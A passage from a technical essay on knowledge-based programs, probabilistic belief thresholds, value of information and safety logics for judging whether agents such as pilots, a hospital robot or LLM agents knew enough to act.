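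4. Repeat until the model checker finds no difference.

For example, an engineer might guess that the robot knows the penicillin is in the right cabinet exactly when it has seen the penicillin there. The model checker would produce a run in which the robot finds the left cabinet empty and so already knows the penicillin is in the right one. The engineer then has to change the test to "the left cabinet was empty".

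If a test is sometimes true when the agent lacks the knowledge, the agent may act when it shouldn't. If the test is sometimes false when the agent has the knowledge, the agent misses a chance to act. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden suggest starting with a test that is clearly sufficient for the knowledge. Each counterexample can then reveal another way of getting the knowledge, which the engineer adds to the test with an "or". This worked in their example, though they note that it need not always work.

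For the robot, suppose the variable *chart* has the value "unread", "allergic" or "not allergic", and *cabinet* has the value "unseen", "full" or "empty". The result is:

| Knowledge guard | Test on local variables |
|---|---|
| ¬Kw allergic | chart = unread |
| K allergic | chart = allergic |
| K ¬allergic ∧ ¬Kw left | chart = not allergic and cabinet = unseen |
| K(¬allergic ∧ left) | chart = not allergic and cabinet = full |
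| K(¬allergic ∧ ¬left) | chart = not allergic and cabinet = empty |

### A case: sending messages anonymously

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden tried the procedure on a system for publishing messages anonymously, which builds on David Chaum's *dining cryptographers* protocol. In that protocol, three cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who. Each pair of neighbours secretly tosses a coin. Everyone announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that anyone who paid announces the opposite. Each coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel out, and the number of people who say "different" is odd if one of them paid and even if nobody did.

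In the extended version, three agents each want to send at most one bit, and there are three time slots for sending. They run the protocol once per slot to reserve slots, then once per slot to send. The result of a round is 1 if an odd number of agents contribute a 1, and 0 otherwise. If two agents reserve the same slot, the result is 0 and both know there is a conflict. If all three reserve it, the result is 1, the same as if only one had.

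In the knowledge-based program, an agent sends in its slot unless it knows there is a conflict. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden point out that a more cautious version would send only if the agent knows there is *no* conflict. The hospital robot needs the more cautious guard, but here a collision only means that the agent has to try again.

Their first guess for the conflict guard was correct: after the reservations, an agent knows that its slot has a conflict exactly when it reserved the slot and the result was 0. The next guard was harder. They wanted to know when an agent can be sure that exactly one agent has reserved a slot, and needed three guesses:

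- They first guessed that the slot's result must be 1 and at least one other slot's result must be 1 too, which rules out that all three agents chose the same slot. The model checker found a counterexample. If agents 1 and 3 both reserve slot 3 and agent 2 reserves slot 1, the results are 1, 0, 0. Agent 1 sees the conflict in its own slot. It can work out that only two agents are involved, since three would have given a 1, so the remaining agent must be alone in slot 1.
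- They added this case, but the model checker found another one. An agent that reserves no slot at all knows that at most two agents can collide, and two would give a 0. A result of 1 therefore means that exactly one agent reserved the slot.
- The third guess added that the same holds for any slot the agent did not reserve itself, and the model checker confirmed it.

The analysis also contradicted a published claim that agents always detect a conflict, at the latest when they send. If all three agents reserve slot 2 and all send a 1, each sees exactly what it would see if it were the only sender. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden add that others made the claim about a system that attaches a checksum to each message. The checksum reveals most conflicts between longer messages, but not a conflict between three identical ones.

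For the same reason, an agent that is the only sender can't be sure that its message got through, even though the other two agents have received it. It would need to see a 1 in a second slot to rule out a three-way conflict.

An agent can even learn from a collision. Suppose all three agents send in slot 1, with messages 1, 1 and 0. Agent 1 sent a 1 but sees the result 0, so it knows that all three collided. It can also work out that one of the others sent a 1, because two 0s would have left the result at 1. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden missed this when they guessed the test for receiving a message, and found it using the model checker. The model checker also confirmed that the protocol with the corrected tests keeps the senders anonymous.

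These results are complete for three agents and three slots, but they don't automatically carry over to four. Some checks of protocols with around 20 steps already took hours.

When the two conditions for a unique implementation hold and the program is certain to stop, engineers don't have to guess the tests. Huang and van der Meyden extended the model checker MCK to compute them automatically. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies this to machines that have to agree on a value. For a single agent, van der Meyden and Vardi show that an algorithm can construct an implementation whenever one exists, even if the guards refer to the future. Their method solves the more general problem of finding a program that meets a given specification about knowledge and time. That general problem is undecidable for two or more agents.

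### How much shorter these programs can be

A knowledge-based program can also be much shorter than an ordinary plan. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) compares the two. Its ordinary plans can branch only on the result of the observation the agent has just made, while a knowledge-based program can branch on anything the agent knows or doesn't know.

In their example, an agent has to make sure that three components of a machine work. The knowledge-based program treats each component in the same way: if you don't know whether it works, test it, and if you know that it is broken, repair it. Suppose the agent knows at the start that component 2 or 3 is broken, and that component 1 works only if both of the others do. The corresponding ordinary plan is:

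1. Repair component 1.
2. Test component 2.
3. If it is broken, repair it, then test component 3 and repair that if necessary.
4. If component 2 works, repair component 3 without testing it.

The plan skips two tests whose results the agent could predict, but it doesn't include the reason for skipping them. It also works only with this starting information, whereas the knowledge-based program works unchanged whether the agent starts out knowing more or knowing less.

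Lang and Zanuttini prove that, for given starting information, every knowledge-based program has an equivalent ordinary plan, but the plan may be exponentially longer. Their proof for programs without loops uses a task in which the agent reads a logical formula and has to make it true or establish that this is impossible. A short knowledge-based program can do this by setting one variable at a time. For each variable, the program's guard tests whether the agent knows that the formula cannot be true with this variable true. A short ordinary plan for this task would give a fast method for deciding the satisfiability of logical formulas, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

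With loops, the proof doesn't depend on any such belief. An ordinary program that stores three yes/no values can distinguish only 8 cases at each line. A knowledge-based program about three yes/no facts can in effect use its evidence set as memory, and there are 255 possible evidence sets. In general, n facts give 2^(2^n) − 1 evidence sets. Lang and Zanuttini use a short knowledge-based program that runs for 2^(2^n) − 1 steps and then stops. An ordinary program of similar length can't run that long and then stop, because it would return to an earlier situation much sooner and then repeat itself for ever.

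Such short programs can be hard to check and hard to find. The table gives the worst-case difficulty for a single agent.

| Question | Without loops | With loops |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program always reach the goal? | in Π₂ᵖ | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is there a program of at most a given length that does? | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is there any program that does? | 2-EXPTIME-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

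Π₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "for every A, is there a B such that…?", and Σ₃ᵖ contains those of the form "is there an A such that for every B there is a C…?". In both, the final condition is quick to check. EXPSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and 2-EXPTIME contains those it can solve in time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Loops make no difference in the last row, because a program that always stops can be written out without them.

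One easier case is an agent that can only sense and whose goal is only to know certain things. Extra observations never do any harm here, so to find out whether some program without loops reaches the goal, it is enough to check whether the agent would reach it by making every available observation. This problem is *coNP-complete*, which makes it as hard as checking that a logical formula is true in all cases. An engineer can start with this check and look for a shorter sequence of observations, or one that uses fewer resources, only if the answer is yes.

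### Evaluating guards at run time or compiling them away

The short program gives the agent more work while it is acting. An agent with an ordinary plan only has to compare its latest observation with the plan's branches, but an agent evaluating a knowledge guard has to work out what follows from everything it has observed. Laverny and Lang describe this as deliberation at execution time in *From Knowledge-Based Programs to Graded Belief-Based Programs, Part I*. In Lang and Zanuttini's formula task, the program is short only because the agent does the difficult reasoning when it evaluates the guards.

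The engineer must therefore choose between two designs. In the first, the agent keeps a representation of its evidence set and evaluates the guards while it runs. This suits an agent that receives information from many sources in an unpredictable order. It can respond to a new kind of message as soon as its model describes what the message means. But 30 yes/no facts give more than a billion states, so the representation has to be compact, and the agent may still be too slow when it must act quickly.

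In the second design, the engineer replaces the guards with ordinary tests in advance. The agent then acts quickly, and the engineer can check the exact program that will run. This is clearly better for the hospital robot, because five simple tests are enough. But the finished program no longer mentions knowledge. A log entry such as "chart = allergic" gives the value of a variable, but not what the robot knew or why that mattered. The engineer should therefore keep the table of guards and tests, so that the robot's explanations can refer to the guards later.

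The table needs to include the model for which the model checker confirmed it. If the hospital starts keeping penicillin in a third cabinet, "cabinet = empty" no longer matches its guard, but the compiled program and any explanation based on the old table would still rely on that match.

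## Acting when the agent can only be nearly sure

The guards in the robot's program rely on a chart that is always right, but real charts contain mistakes. About 10% of patients have a penicillin allergy on their medical record, and more than 95% of those patients can tolerate penicillin, according to *Evaluating penicillin allergy clinical decision-making tools to enhance penicillin allergy delabeling*. A robot that reads "allergic" therefore doesn't know that the patient is allergic. The opposite mistake, where the chart omits an allergy the patient has, is more dangerous. If that can ever happen, the robot never knows that a patient is not allergic, so it never gives anyone penicillin.

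A hospital that wants to use penicillin at all has to accept some errors. It might require that 99% of penicillin deliveries go to patients who are not allergic. "Not allergic" is then no longer a necessary condition for delivering, so the knowledge of preconditions principle doesn't apply. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) works out what the agent must believe instead.

### The probability of being right and the average belief

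A *probabilistic constraint* on an action a has the form

Pr(p holds when the agent performs a, given that it performs a) ≥ t,

where p is a fact and t is the threshold, here 0.99. The agent's *degree of belief* in p is the probability of p given its local state, Pr(p | ℓ). If 90% of the patients whose charts look a certain way are not allergic, the robot believes to degree 0.9 that such a patient is not allergic.

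The main theorem links the two. Under an assumption explained below, the probability that p holds when the agent performs a equals the agent's average degree of belief in p when it performs a. Suppose the robot makes 90% of its penicillin deliveries with certainty and 10% with belief 0.9. The average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99,

so the robot meets the hospital's requirement, although it makes one delivery in ten with a belief below 0.99.

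The theorem follows from grouping the deliveries by the robot's local state. Within each group, the share of patients who are not allergic equals the robot's degree of belief, so the overall share is its average degree of belief across all deliveries. If the threshold is 1, the average can reach it only if the robot is certain every time, which is the original principle.

The sorting argument assumes that, in any given local state, the agent's choice to act doesn't make p more or less likely:

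Pr(p and a | ℓ) = Pr(p | ℓ) × Pr(a | ℓ)

Zamir and Moses call this *local-state independence*. It can fail when an agent chooses at random. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to send a nurse a reminder, and she checks the patient's wristband if she gets one but not otherwise. Before the toss, the robot's degree of belief that she will check is 0.5, so its average belief when it sends the reminder is also 0.5. But the probability that she checks, given that the robot sends the reminder, is 1.

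The assumption always holds if the agent's local state determines whether it acts, or if p depends only on what has happened so far. A patient's allergy depends only on the past, so the hospital can rely on the theorem even if its robot makes random choices. The theorem also requires a probability for every uncertain event. If the engineer cannot say how often charts omit an allergy, the robot has no degree of belief to average.

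### How rarely the belief can reach the threshold

An agent can satisfy a probabilistic constraint while sometimes acting against its own evidence. In an example from Zamir and Moses, Alice and Bob should fire together, and when Alice fires, the probability that both do must be at least 0.95. Each message between them gets lost with probability 0.1. Alice sends Bob two messages. Bob fires if he receives at least one, and he sends her a message beforehand saying whether he will. Alice then fires regardless of what she hears from him.

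Bob misses both messages with probability 0.01, so he and Alice fire together 99% of the time. But when Bob's "no" reaches Alice, she fires even though she is certain that he won't. If she didn't fire in that case, the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise from 0.99 to about 0.999.

Alice's belief falls short of the threshold in only 0.9% of cases, but an agent can satisfy such a constraint even if its belief rarely reaches the threshold. For any threshold below 1, Zamir and Moses construct a system that meets the constraint and in which the agent's belief reaches the threshold with arbitrarily small probability.

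Their construction also works for the robot. Suppose it makes 10,000 penicillin deliveries, 9,900 of them to patients who are not allergic. A laboratory has confirmed that 100 of these patients are not allergic. The robot cannot tell the remaining 9,800 non-allergic patients from the 100 allergic ones, so its belief that any one of them is not allergic is 9,800/9,900, or about 0.9899. The robot meets the 99% requirement exactly, yet its belief reaches 0.99 in only 1% of deliveries. If the laboratory had confirmed only one patient, the robot's belief would reach 0.99 in only one delivery out of 10,000.

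### What the constraint does guarantee

In that construction, the belief is only slightly below 0.99. A few certain cases can make up for a tiny shortfall in all the others, but they can't make up for a large one. The positive theorem makes this precise:

If the threshold is 1 − δε, then when the agent acts, its degree of belief is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the robot made more than a fraction δ of its deliveries with a belief below 1 − ε. Each of these would have a probability of error above ε, so these deliveries alone would make the overall error rate greater than δε.

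For the hospital's requirement, δε = 0.01. The engineer can divide this between δ and ε in different ways:

| Degree of belief | Share of deliveries that must reach it |
|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | at least 98% |
| at least 0.8 | at least 95% |
| at least 0.9 | at least 90% |
| at least 0.98 | at least 50% |
| at least 0.99 | no guarantee |

The third row has δ = ε = 0.1. The robot that makes 90% of its deliveries with certainty and 10% with belief 0.9 easily satisfies it, since its belief is never below 0.9. The last row repeats the negative result.

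When δ and ε are equal, Zamir and Moses say that the agent must *probably approximately know* p, meaning that it is likely to have a strong belief in p when it acts. This replaces "must know" when the specification allows errors. The requirement is weak when the threshold is low. If the hospital required only 75%, the robot would need a belief of at least 0.5 in at least half of its deliveries.

### Protecting the average or the individual patient

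The hospital could instead set a *belief threshold* for every act, so that the robot may deliver penicillin only when it believes to degree 0.99 or more that this patient is not allergic. Given local-state independence, a robot that obeys this rule also meets the 99% requirement on average. But a robot can meet the average requirement without obeying the rule, as in the example where 10% of deliveries are doubtful.

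The difference matters to patients. In 1,000 deliveries, that robot will on average give penicillin to 10 allergic people, all of them among the 100 doubtful cases. Each of those 100 patients faces a 10% risk, which the robot's certainty about the other 900 does not reduce. Criminal courts apply a threshold to each conviction. A judge who must be sure beyond reasonable doubt may not convict a defendant whose guilt is in doubt on the grounds that the previous nine cases were clear.

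If an engineer limits only the average damage, planning software may produce worse behaviour than intended. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must cross a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has rocks with probability 0.5, and rocks cause 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. Expected damage must not exceed 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

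If the sensor reports rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 8, and otherwise it is 2. These average 5, so the best plan under the limit is to take tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. In half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel where it expects to exceed the limit, even though a safe tunnel is next to it. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*. If the rover replanned after the sensor reported rocks, it would abandon this plan and choose tunnel B.

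Their repair applies the limit at every point the rover can reach, given what it believes there and the expected damage so far. They consider a ban on any possible violation too cautious, since an uncertain agent could then do very little. Such a ban would again require the robot to know that the patient is not allergic. The hospital should also apply the repaired limit to each patient separately. If it only limited the expected number of errors for a whole shift, the robot could still take a large risk with one patient and offset it by taking smaller risks with the others.

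*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) combines both kinds of limit by requiring the agent's future beliefs to meet a threshold with at least a given probability. A hospital could require the agent's belief to reach 0.99 in at least 95% of deliveries, but the rule would not protect patients in the other 5%.

A belief threshold for every act also has a weakness, because a robot can meet it by knowing less. Suppose the robot never reads the notes that separate the 100 doubtful patients from the other 900. All 1,000 now look the same to it, and 990 of them are not allergic, so its belief that any given patient is not allergic is 0.99. It is allowed to give penicillin to everyone, including the same 10 allergic people. The threshold therefore protects individual patients only if the robot must also look for information that would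 tell them apart.

### Stated confidence is not degree of belief

The degree of belief in these theorems is how often, across the whole system, p is true when the agent has this local state. It need not match the confidence an agent reports when asked. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chance of completing a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 on reported confidence would have let these agents go ahead.

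Stated confidence can still be useful for deciding which cases to check first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that such scores help rank an agent's actions by likelihood of success, but need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities. Training can narrow the gap between confidence and success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for confidence that matched how its tasks eventually turned out. In simulated household tasks, the average gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

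That is a large improvement, but even a gap of 0.05 is too big for a threshold of 0.99. The engineer has to compare the robot's confidence figures with actual results, and this takes many cases. Even if the robot makes no errors, the engineer needs about 300 deliveries at a given confidence level to be 95% sure that the error rate at that level is below 1%.

### When another observation is worth making

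A robot that is not sure enough can act on the information it has or make another observation. Another observation is worth making if it could change the robot's action and the expected gain is greater than the utility lost by making it. *The Value of Information and Control* defines the *value of information* as the extra expected utility an agent gets from knowing something when it decides. This value is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the agent observes. An imperfect test of a fact is never worth more than perfect information about that fact.

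Suppose that giving penicillin to an allergic patient does 99 units of harm, and giving the substitute to a patient who is not allergic does 1. If the patient is allergic with probability q, the expected harm is 99q for penicillin and 1 − q for the substitute. Penicillin is better when q is below 1%, which matches the hospital's threshold of 0.99 for believing that the patient is not allergic.

If the robot hasn't read the notes, q is 1% for every patient, and both medicines have an expected loss of 0.99. If it reads them, it finds no risk in 90% of cases and gives penicillin with no loss. In the other 10%, q is 10%, so it fetches the substitute, with an expected loss of 0.9. The average expected loss falls to 0.09. Reading the notes therefore saves 0.90 units per patient, and the robot should do it if the loss from reading them is less than that.

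For a doubtful patient, the robot could also order a blood test. Suppose the test detects 95% of allergies and correctly clears 90% of patients without one. If the robot follows the result, its expected cost is

0.1 × 0.05 × 99 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.585.

This is 0.315 less than the 0.9 the robot expects without the test. But if the test detected only 90% of allergies, it would be worth nothing for this patient, because the probability of an allergy after a negative result would still be about 1.2% and the robot would fetch the substitute anyway.

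The same test can be worth more for one patient than another. PEN-FAST, a scoring rule described in *Drug allergy*, uses a patient's history to estimate the chance that a reported penicillin allergy would show up in an allergy test. The table applies the invented costs and the better blood test to PEN-FAST's four risk groups. It treats the estimated chance as the probability of an allergy and uses 0.5% for the lowest group.

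| PEN-FAST score | Chance of allergy | Best action without the blood test | Value of the blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1% | penicillin | 0.37 |
| 1–2 | about 5% | substitute | 0.61 |
| 3 | about 20% | substitute | 0 |
| 4–5 | about 50% | substitute | 0 |

With these losses, the test can change the robot's action only if the chance of an allergy is between about 0.1% and 15%. If testing adds a loss of 0.3 units, it is worthwhile only between about 0.4% and 10%. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to test or treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) traces this reasoning to Pauker and Kassirer and gives formulas for both ends of the range.

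Expected-utility calculations imply that doctors should start treating one form of tuberculosis when its probability is above 2–3%, but most doctors say they would wait until it is above 20–50%. This may be because they give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. An engineer who asks doctors for a threshold may therefore build a very different robot from one who asks them how bad each kind of mistake would be and calculates the threshold.

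### Observations that are useful only together

Judging each observation by itself can mislead. In the original hospital task, with a reliable chart, looking in the cabinet alone doesn't make the robot any more likely to choose the right medicine, so it has no value on its own. But once the robot has read the chart, looking in the cabinet raises its chance of choosing correctly from 75% to 100%. The engineer should therefore compare whole sequences of observations, as in planning.

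In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a benchmark of 43 planning tasks for AI agents. A human or simulated operator holds facts that are missing from the agent's records, and the agent has to ask for them. To measure a fact's value without using probabilities, the benchmark takes the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds, and calculates how much worse than the best plan that plan can turn out to be. In one task, learning that each passenger's ride is limited to 25 minutes has no value to an agent that knows only the records, but it matters once the agent knows the other missing facts.

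Each important fact in the benchmark can have a "twin" that sounds just as important but never changes the best plan. For example, the best plan depends on vehicle 1 having to be back by 10:00, but not on vehicle 2 having to be back by 10:40. The four language models that Tang and colleagues tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, 58–98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when they got all the facts at the start.

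Calculating the value of a question can help an agent decide whether to ask it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules, such as asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. A fixed level doesn't account for what is at stake. A robot that is 95% sure penicillin is safe for a patient should still ask before giving it, but it needn't ask which of two equally good routes to take to the ward.

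## Judging afterwards whether an agent knew enough to act

Suppose a nurse has given penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. An inquiry has to work back from that action to what she didn't know, whereas the derivations so far went from the actions an agent should perform to the knowledge it needs.

The knowledge of preconditions principle is little help here, because it assumes that the agent never breaks the rule. The patient is allergic, so the nurse did not know that he wasn't, since nobody can know something false. But she may have felt sure that he wasn't, or she may have taken a chance, aware that she hadn't checked.

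### From an unsafe action to missing knowledge

Ahrenbach designed *Dynamic Agent Safety Logic* for inquiries of this kind. The idea behind it is that a pilot's input shows what the pilot believes about the aircraft, namely that it is in a state in which the input is safe. As before, pre(a) states when an action a is possible, and pre_s(a) when it is safe. The logic includes the knowledge axiom and the two properties of belief mentioned earlier, consistency (B p → ¬B ¬p) and believing what one knows (K p → B p). Its other main axioms are:

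- B p → B K p. An agent that believes something also believes that it knows it.
- B p → K B p. An agent that believes something knows that it believes it.
- does(a) → B pre_s(a). An agent performs an action only if it believes that the action is safe.

Ahrenbach writes the last axiom with a special symbol for performing an action. But a formula with this symbol can be true under the logic's definitions whenever the action is possible, even if nobody performs it. Taken literally, the axiom would imply that pilots believe everything they could do is safe. Writing does(a) instead avoids this problem and matches his explanation of the axiom.

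The main theorem concerns an agent that acts while the safety precondition is false:

1. does(a) ∧ ¬pre_s(a). The agent performs an unsafe action.
2. ¬K pre_s(a). The safety precondition is false, so the agent does not know it.
3. B pre_s(a). The agent acts, so it believes that the action is safe.
4. B K pre_s(a). It therefore believes that it knows this.
5. ¬B ¬K pre_s(a). Its beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe that it lacks this knowledge.
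6. ¬K ¬K pre_s(a). It believes whatever it knows, so it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

The agent thus doesn't know that the action is safe, and doesn't know that it doesn't know. In other words, its introspection has failed.

Only line 2 uses the fact that the action was unsafe. Lines 3 to 6 follow for every action, safe or not, so no agent in this logic acts while aware that it lacks the knowledge. The logic cannot represent a nurse who knows that she hasn't checked and takes a chance. Anyone who uses it in an inquiry therefore assumes from the start that she felt sure.

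A safety precondition usually has several parts, and the same argument applies to each part that is false. If penicillin is safe only when the patient is not allergic and the dose is right, and only the dose was wrong, then the nurse falsely believed that the dose was right. For a part that is true, the logic implies only that she believed it, so her belief may have been knowledge or a lucky guess.

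### Air France 447

In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic. Ice had probably blocked an airspeed probe, so the airspeed indicators disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from Normal Law, a mode in which the computer protects the aircraft against stalling, to Alternate Law 2, which lacks some of these protections. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. According to Ahrenbach, who worked from the official French report, the only explanation is that the pilot mistakenly believed the aircraft was still in Normal Law.

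The table shows how he describes this moment.

| | Actual configuration | Safety precondition for a hard nose-up input |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control mode | Alternate Law 2 | Normal Law |
| Left airspeed indicator | very slow | cruising speed |
| Middle airspeed indicator | very slow | cruising speed |
| Right airspeed indicator | cruising speed | cruising speed |

The input was possible in the actual configuration, but three of the four safety conditions were false. Ahrenbach used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a pilot who makes this input in this configuration does not know that the safety precondition holds and does not know that he doesn't know. He also proved the same result for any agent, any input and any configuration in which the safety precondition is false.

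Coq checks that these theorems follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the accident. Ahrenbach calls the case study overly simplified. It covers one input at one moment and divides continuous readings, such as speed, into a few bands. The flight recorder did not record the right-hand indicator, so he assumed it was still correct. The safety precondition is also a single exact configuration, so a hard nose-up input would count as unsafe if any indicator showed something else.

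These choices affect what the logic implies about the pilot. If we apply it to each false condition separately, it implies that he believed the aircraft was in Normal Law, which is plausible. But it also implies that he believed the left and middle indicators showed cruising speed, which is less plausible because a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected may well notice that his indicators disagree.

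The analysis of Copa flight 201, which crashed in Panama in 1992, raises a similar doubt. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows how far the plane is tilting, wrongly showed a bank to the left, and he rolled the plane 80 degrees to the right. A backup indicator was working correctly. Ahrenbach makes it a safety condition that the backup also shows a left bank, and infers that the captain believed it did. But the captain may not have looked at the backup, and so may have had no belief about what it showed.

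### Two properties that would prevent unsafe actions

Ahrenbach proposes two properties that a cockpit could guarantee. *Safety Negative Introspection* requires that whenever a safety precondition is false, the agent knows that it does not know it to be true:

¬pre_s(a) → K ¬K pre_s(a)

*Unsafety Delivery* requires that the agent know the safety precondition is false:

¬pre_s(a) → K ¬pre_s(a)

Unsafety Delivery implies Safety Negative Introspection. Ahrenbach's proof uses the axioms about belief, but the knowledge axiom is enough. Nobody can know something false, so ¬p → ¬K p is true in every state, and the agent knows it. If the agent also knows ¬p, it knows the consequence, ¬K p.

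The reverse does not hold. Suppose the hospital robot has not read an allergic patient's chart. It knows it doesn't know that the patient has no allergies, but it doesn't know that the patient is allergic.

Within the logic, the weaker property, Safety Negative Introspection, is enough to prevent every unsafe action. By the main theorem, an agent that performs an unsafe action does not know that it lacks the knowledge it needs. This contradicts the property, which guarantees that the agent does know this.

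This matters for design because the weaker property is much easier to achieve. A cockpit computer has to detect a fault before it can report that a condition is false. When airspeed indicators disagree, the computer may be unable to identify the faulty one, but it can still mark the airspeed as unconfirmed. In a hospital, an "allergies not checked" label would serve the same purpose.

Ahrenbach also proposes a monitor that checks each of the pilot's inputs against its safety precondition. If the precondition is false, the computer works out which readings the pilot has missed. To avoid overloading the pilot with more information, it then dims the irrelevant displays until the pilot corrects the input.

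### Missing introspection or a false belief?

In a 2018 report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues examined an earlier version of the logic that Ahrenbach had developed with Alwyn Goodloe. They rebuilt it in PVS, another program for checking proofs, and found the proofs valid but the conclusions unconvincing.

One objection is that the earlier axioms did not connect an action with the condition that makes it safe. Air India flight 855 crashed after its captain's indicator wrongly showed a bank to the right and he steered hard to the left. The analysis attributes the crash to his lack of introspection about whether all the indicators showed a right bank. Alves and colleagues point out that the proof would still work if this condition were replaced with "today is Christmas Day", provided it wasn't Christmas.

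As transcribed, the axiom applies to any condition, including a contradiction. Anyone who acts would then have to believe a contradiction, which the other axioms rule out. The later logic avoids this problem by giving each action its own safety precondition, but the engineer still has to choose the right one.

Alves and colleagues also argue that a false belief explains these accidents better than missing introspection does. The Air India captain wrongly believed that the plane was banking to the right. Alves and colleagues derive this explanation from the same axioms. The derivation above reaches it at line 3, so it doesn't depend on the axiom B p → B K p used in line 4. An inquiry can therefore draw three conclusions from an unsafe action, each needing more assumptions than the one before.

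| Conclusion about the agent | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| It did not know that the action was safe. | Nobody can know something false. |
| It falsely believed that the action was safe. | Also, agents act only when they believe an action is safe. |
| It did not know that it did not know. | Also, agents believe that they know whatever they believe, have consistent beliefs and believe whatever they know. |

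The axiom B p → B K p, which says that an agent who believes p also believes that it knows p, is the most questionable of these assumptions. Alves and colleagues note that it reverses the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's version, B K p → B p, and ask why the analysis needs beliefs about knowledge at all. People also often believe things without believing that they know them. For example, someone can believe that a shop is still open but admit that they don't know.

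The axiom is also incompatible with knowledge as defined by an evidence set. Lines 3 to 6 show that an agent that believes p never knows that it doesn't know p. But an agent whose knowledge comes from an evidence set always knows when it doesn't know something, so if it believes p, it must know p. The agent could then have no false beliefs, and the logic could not describe these accidents.

Alves and colleagues mention but do not examine a possible compromise that requires this kind of introspection only for true facts. Together with the other axioms, this requirement makes every true belief count as knowledge. The accidents would still be classified as failures of introspection, because the safety preconditions were false. But a pilot who guessed right would count as knowing, and Li's repair of Åqvist's paradox has the same weakness.

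The assumption that agents act only when they believe an action is safe can fail too. The pilots of Birgenair flight 301, which had a blocked airspeed probe, and Aeroperu flight 603, which had maintenance tape over its pressure sensors, knew that their instruments were faulty. According to Alves and colleagues, they could not fly the aircraft safely without the data. Once a plane is in the air, its pilots have to do something, even if they don't believe that any of their options is safe. A robot that may deliver penicillin when it is 99% sure also acts even though it knows that it isn't certain.

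The assumption also requires the agent to know which conditions make an action safe. Alves and colleagues consider it an open question whether the Air France pilot was unaware that the aircraft was in an alternate mode, or knew this but not that the mode removed the stall protection. In the second case, the logic wrongly implies that he believed the aircraft was in Normal Law, when his false belief was about what the alternate mode does. The difference matters to an airline because a clearer display could correct a mistake about which mode the aircraft is in, while a pilot who doesn't know what the mode does needs training.

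To show the alternative, Alves and colleagues built a small model in which the pilot's beliefs are variables that may or may not match the aircraft's actual state. They asked a model checker whether the aircraft could stall without the pilot holding contradictory beliefs, and it found a run with four steps:

1. The airspeed probes become blocked, the autopilot disconnects and the stall protection switches off.
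2. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off, and the instruments start to disagree.
3. The pilot still believes that the stall protection is on and pulls back the stick.
4. The aircraft stalls.

This explanation is easier to follow than a theorem about knowledge of ignorance, and it includes the order of events. But it explains less than it seems to, because Alves and colleagues hand-coded the rule that makes the pilot pull back in step 3. They regard both approaches as too preliminary to adopt or reject.

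The two diagnoses also suggest different remedies. If the problem is missing introspection, the cockpit should draw the pilot's attention to what he or she hasn't confirmed. If the problem is a false belief, Alves and colleagues would rather have the computer compare all its sensors and remove the source of the error, or challenge the action. In the Air India case, several other instruments showed the correct attitude, and the flight engineer tried to point them out to the captain.

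### Whether a language-model agent had enough evidence

Agents based on language models now cancel bookings, edit files and manage customer accounts by calling software tools. They are easier to judge than pilots in one respect, because a log can record everything the tools returned. An investigator can use the log to work out the agent's evidence set without guessing what the agent believed.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, turn this into a test of whether an agent was entitled to act. If a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the request rests on the claim that exactly one reservation fits. The evidence *entails* a claim that holds in every state of the evidence set, *refutes* one that holds in none, and otherwise leaves it *open*. An action is *licensed* if each claim behind it meets at least one of these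 conditions:

- The evidence entails it.
- The agent has raised it with the user, who has settled it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while it is still possible to undo the action.

The agent can thus act without knowing that a claim is true, but only if the user has a chance to object.

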